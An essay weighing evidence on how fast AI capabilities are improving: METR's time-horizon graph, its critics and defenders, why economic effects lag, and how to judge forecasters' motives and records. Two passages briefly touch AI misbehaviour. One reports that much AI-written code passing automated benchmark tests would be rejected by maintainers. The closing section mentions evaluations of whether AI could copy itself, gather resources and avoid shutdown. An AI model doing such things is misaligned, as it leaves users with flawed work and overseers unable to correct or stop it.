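Doubters often say that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. In *Against the METR graph*, Nathan Witkin lists several ways in which METR's original tasks differ from real jobs. All the tasks can be scored automatically, none involves working with others, and few penalize mistakes. METR had acknowledged most of these differences. Witkin also objects that METR measured how long the tasks take humans using a small, unrepresentative sample of people.

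emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* makes a related point, that AI does best when a reliable test can tell it whether it has succeeded. Real software work often has no such test. METR itself found that maintainers of software projects would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that had passed the automatic tests of SWE-bench, a popular coding benchmark.

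OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents completed on their own in real research rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and the share of four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

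The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, uses these data to argue that popular forecasts are far too high. He estimated that the longest research tasks agents can complete 80% of the time are about nine minutes long at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks were roughly six hours for Google and nine for OpenAI, or 41 and 33 times as long.

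Part of this gap arises because METR times its tasks using generally skilled programmers, and Naam notes that a specialist might be up to ten times as fast. A task that METR counts as nine hours could take an OpenAI researcher less than an hour. A full tenfold difference would reduce the gaps to about fourfold and threefold.

Exponential growth would also close a 33-fold gap in about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. If the gap were the only problem, the forecasts would be a couple of years early but could still be right about the direction. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

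OpenAI's data on longer tasks look more favourable to the forecasters. Agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October (35%) than they had on two-to-four-hour tasks in March (23%). So the tasks they could complete about a quarter of the time more than doubled in length in seven months. Agents also completed 46% of tasks roughly ten times as long as Naam's 16 minutes. If success falls this slowly as tasks get longer, many failures on short tasks probably have little to do with length, and an 80% standard may mostly measure the other causes of failure. Those causes still matter a great deal to someone who needs dependable help.

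Both readings depend on what researchers choose to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may come from a change in the tasks. The success rate will rise if researchers learn to delegate what agents do well, and fall if they start delegating vaguer work. Infobae also describes an internal poll in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to the help of a mid-career engineer with a 2024 model. These researchers work for the company that makes the model, and the METR trial is a reason not to rely on such impressions, but their answer is hard to explain if the tool had barely improved.

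METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled also counts against Naam's view. He replies that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who attribute much of the acceleration to greater spending. In a separate essay, *Can AI self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?*, Naam estimates that the process by which AI improves AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he "could well be next".

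METR has since tried to measure messier work in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some abilities were still growing exponentially, but that models did worse where the work required judgment. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

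*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. AI agents were given the main questions from two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who had written the papers reviewed and rejected both attempts. The agents had proposed some impressive directions, but dropped them after trying them on poor or synthetic data, and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approach. But they were unusually well qualified to judge, having spent months on the same questions.

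None of this evidence shows that progress is slow, because an agent that fails more than half its tasks can still be improving quickly. People who focus on the failures and people who focus on the trend may both be reading the data correctly.

### Why effects lag behind abilities

The commentator Richard Hanania accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI were right, and says this makes the lack of disruption more puzzling. He asks where the growth and the job losses are. Doubters with no stake in the answer could ask the same question, since most people notice a technology mainly through its effects.

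A rule from computer engineering, Amdahl's law, explains part of the delay. If AI makes a share p of some work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

In a 2026 study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI had increased programmers' coding activity by up to 180%, to 2.8 times its previous level, but the number of software releases by only 30%. If writing code is a third of the work of producing software, as in Arvind Narayanan's rough division, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, the formula gives 27% more software. Making the coding a hundred times as fast would raise this only to 49%.

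The close match with the study is probably partly luck, because more coding activity isn't the same as faster coding. Downloads also didn't rise to match the releases, so some of the extra software may have been of little use. Still, a person who saw only the finished products could easily conclude that AI coding tools had hardly changed, even while programmers were using them to produce far more code. The limit would disappear if AI learned to do the other two-thirds of the work.

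### Responsible scepticism

Dan Williams uses "responsible AI scepticism" for doubt that accepts how fast AI's abilities have grown. Responsible sceptics, as he describes them, doubt what he calls the superintelligence perspective, the view that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, soon afterwards far surpass the most capable people at nearly everything, and then transform the world very quickly. They don't dismiss today's systems as fancy autocomplete or assume that human abilities depend on something no machine could reproduce.

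One of Williams's reasons is that changes on this scale almost never happen, so the claim needs extraordinary evidence. A person needs no motive to reason this way. A low starting estimate justifies demanding strong evidence, but someone who has already taken it into account shouldn't use it again to dismiss each new result. The starting estimate is also hard to choose because it depends on which past events are used for comparison. Sudden transformations of the whole world are very rare, but AI now often passes tests that experts thought were years away.

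Williams sympathises with the sceptics but knows of no argument that refutes the superintelligence perspective. He therefore thinks sceptics have to allow that it might be true and that governments should take the possibility into account. He also thinks the best sceptical arguments cast doubt on the speed and scale of AI progress but not its direction. They suggest that AI will improve more slowly and unevenly than its most enthusiastic forecasters expect.

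### What a motive can show

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a belief because of where it came from. An example is dismissing a translator's low opinion of a translation system only because she fears for her job.

Motives are relevant when the listener has to take someone's word. METR's estimate of Anthropic's progress rests partly on findings that Anthropic redacted, so readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see. They may fairly ask about METR's relations with Anthropic. Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Readers don't have to trust Anthropic about the Riemann proof, because anyone with enough computing power can check it.

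Most arguments about AI fall between these cases. Naam's readers can repeat his arithmetic, but he chose the 80% standard, and a 50% standard would have produced a less dramatic gap. A suspected motive is a good reason to look for such choices and see how much depends on them, but we can't infer from the motive what we will find.

Judging an argument by who funds it can also mislead. Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* uses Naam's chart to answer a critic who had extrapolated benchmark trends. Mechanize, a company that wants AI to automate as much work as possible, sponsors the essay, so a reader judging by the sponsor would have expected the opposite conclusion.

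### Questions for a single dispute

Nobody can randomly assign people a stake in a real-world argument, but some questions make it easier to tell whether someone is following the evidence. These questions apply equally to doubters and enthusiasts.

One test is whether the person said in advance what would change their mind. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Less than two months later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours. Because the estimate for Opus 4.6 was noisy, she also checked the individual tasks and found that the model had solved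 14 of the 19 longest at least some of the time. Because she had published a range, readers could see how far she had moved and why.

The direction of a person's revisions is also informative. Someone who uses evidence well shouldn't be able to predict which way they will revise next, because if they could, they should already have revised. Suppose a forecaster moves the expected date of some achievement from 2060 to 2050, then to 2042, 2035 and 2030. If each revision were equally likely to make the date earlier or later, the chance of all four going in the same direction would be one in eight. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the forecaster has been moving too little each time. Cotra's title acknowledges this kind of pattern with the word "again".

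Enthusiasts should likewise become less confident after disappointing results. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) wrote that he had thought AI might reach an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached only two to three hours, and he wrote that progress had been somewhat, but not much, faster than in earlier years. In 2026 he was too cautious. According to Mowshowitz, he expected AI to speed up research by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 that year.

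Betting forces people to be precise. Someone who thinks a claim has a 10% chance of being true should be willing to risk up to $9 to win $1 if it is false. Someone who says a thing will certainly never happen, but refuses that bet, is probably less sure than they sound. But people also refuse bets because they dislike gambling, can't afford to lose or don't trust the wording, so a refusal proves little. Bets can also take a long time to settle. Lee and his friend Ryan Avent made one about driverless cars in 2010, and Lee won it in 2026.

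It also helps to ask whether people without the same stake agree. If radiologists doubt a scan-reading system, and statisticians who have examined the same results doubt it too, the radiologists' jobs are unlikely to be the reason. But outsiders may know less, as many superforecasters did in 2022. The best comparison is with people who understand the evidence and would be content with either answer, but they can be hard to find. Kirgis's team includes Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who are known for doubting explosive AI progress. The team therefore recruited some co-authors who didn't share that view, and reported where its members disagreed. They also want critics of their position to help run future tests.

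### Marcus and Kokotajlo

Gary Marcus has said in advance what would prove him wrong. At the end of 2024 he made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, which Marcus will lose if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. The tasks include following the plot of a new film and turning published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

His response to good news about AI is harder to assess. When METR estimated a horizon of about 16 hours for the model Claude Mythos Preview, Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, called the model "awfully good at coding" relative to its predecessors. But he objected that completing half of the tasks is a low bar, and that METR has no data for success rates of 95% or 99%. That is a fair complaint about reliability, but it doesn't count for much against rapid progress, since Witkin, another critic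 of METR's graph, notes that the horizon at 80% success has risen at a similar rate.

Marcus also attributed much of the recent improvement to symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check code, and said this vindicated his view that neural networks need such help. He held that view long before the improvement, so he isn't inventing an excuse. But if he takes stalled progress as evidence that neural networks are limited, and rapid progress as evidence that they needed tools, neither result can count against him. To avoid this, he could say how well a model without these tools would have to do to change his mind. Gemini's gold-medal answers at the 2025 Olympiad were already a difficult case for him, because the model wrote its proofs in ordinary language without passing them to a symbolic program.

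Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, is an enthusiast only in the sense that he expects rapid progress, which he fears. Some of his scenario's predictions for specific dates were too high. In August 2025, commenters in the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) pointed out that the best score on SWE-bench was about 75%, when the scenario required 85% by the end of the month. The best score was still below 85% at the end of the year. One version of the forecast predicted that AI would complete four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2025. GPT-5 managed 25 minutes, and METR's figure for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 was between three and four hours, so that prediction was a few months early.

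Kokotajlo has revised his forecasts in both directions, moving his dates later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Williams also credits him with a 2021 scenario that described the next five years surprisingly well. His case is weaker on whether people without his stake agree with him. His reputation depends on AI arriving early, and the median members of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert and superforecaster panels expected human-level AI around two decades later than he did, although they answered before METR's report on Anthropic.

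Kokotajlo's record shows more willingness to revise in response to unwelcome results than Marcus's, but the wider panel is closer to Marcus on when human-level AI will arrive. Neither record reveals a hidden motive, but both show which claims to watch. Marcus's bet will be settled in about a year.

### When honest disagreement persists

In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried to find out why informed people disagree so much about the danger from AI. It used an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together on research that both sides accept as fair. The participants were 11 people worried about AI, all experts in the subject, and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters. According to the institute's report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the median worried participant gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human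 extinction or a collapse nearly as bad. The median sceptic gave 0.12%.

The participants read each other's arguments, discussed them for weeks and could explain the opposing view, but neither group moved far towards the other. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their minds the most. One of the best questions was whether an independent evaluator such as METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of 20.

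The two groups made fairly similar forecasts for the years up to 2030, so different views of near-term progress explained little of the disagreement. They differed more over how quickly the world can change and how well people would respond to a dangerous AI. When the institute asked about a wider range of severe harms over the next thousand years, the sceptics' median estimate was 30% and the worried group's was 40%. Many of the sceptics apparently thought that AI could do enormous damage, but that it would take much longer.

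The institute didn't measure what participants stood to gain or lose, and both groups had reputations to protect. But the participants had named the evidence that would change their minds and spent weeks considering their opponents' best arguments, and they still disagreed by a factor of more than 150.
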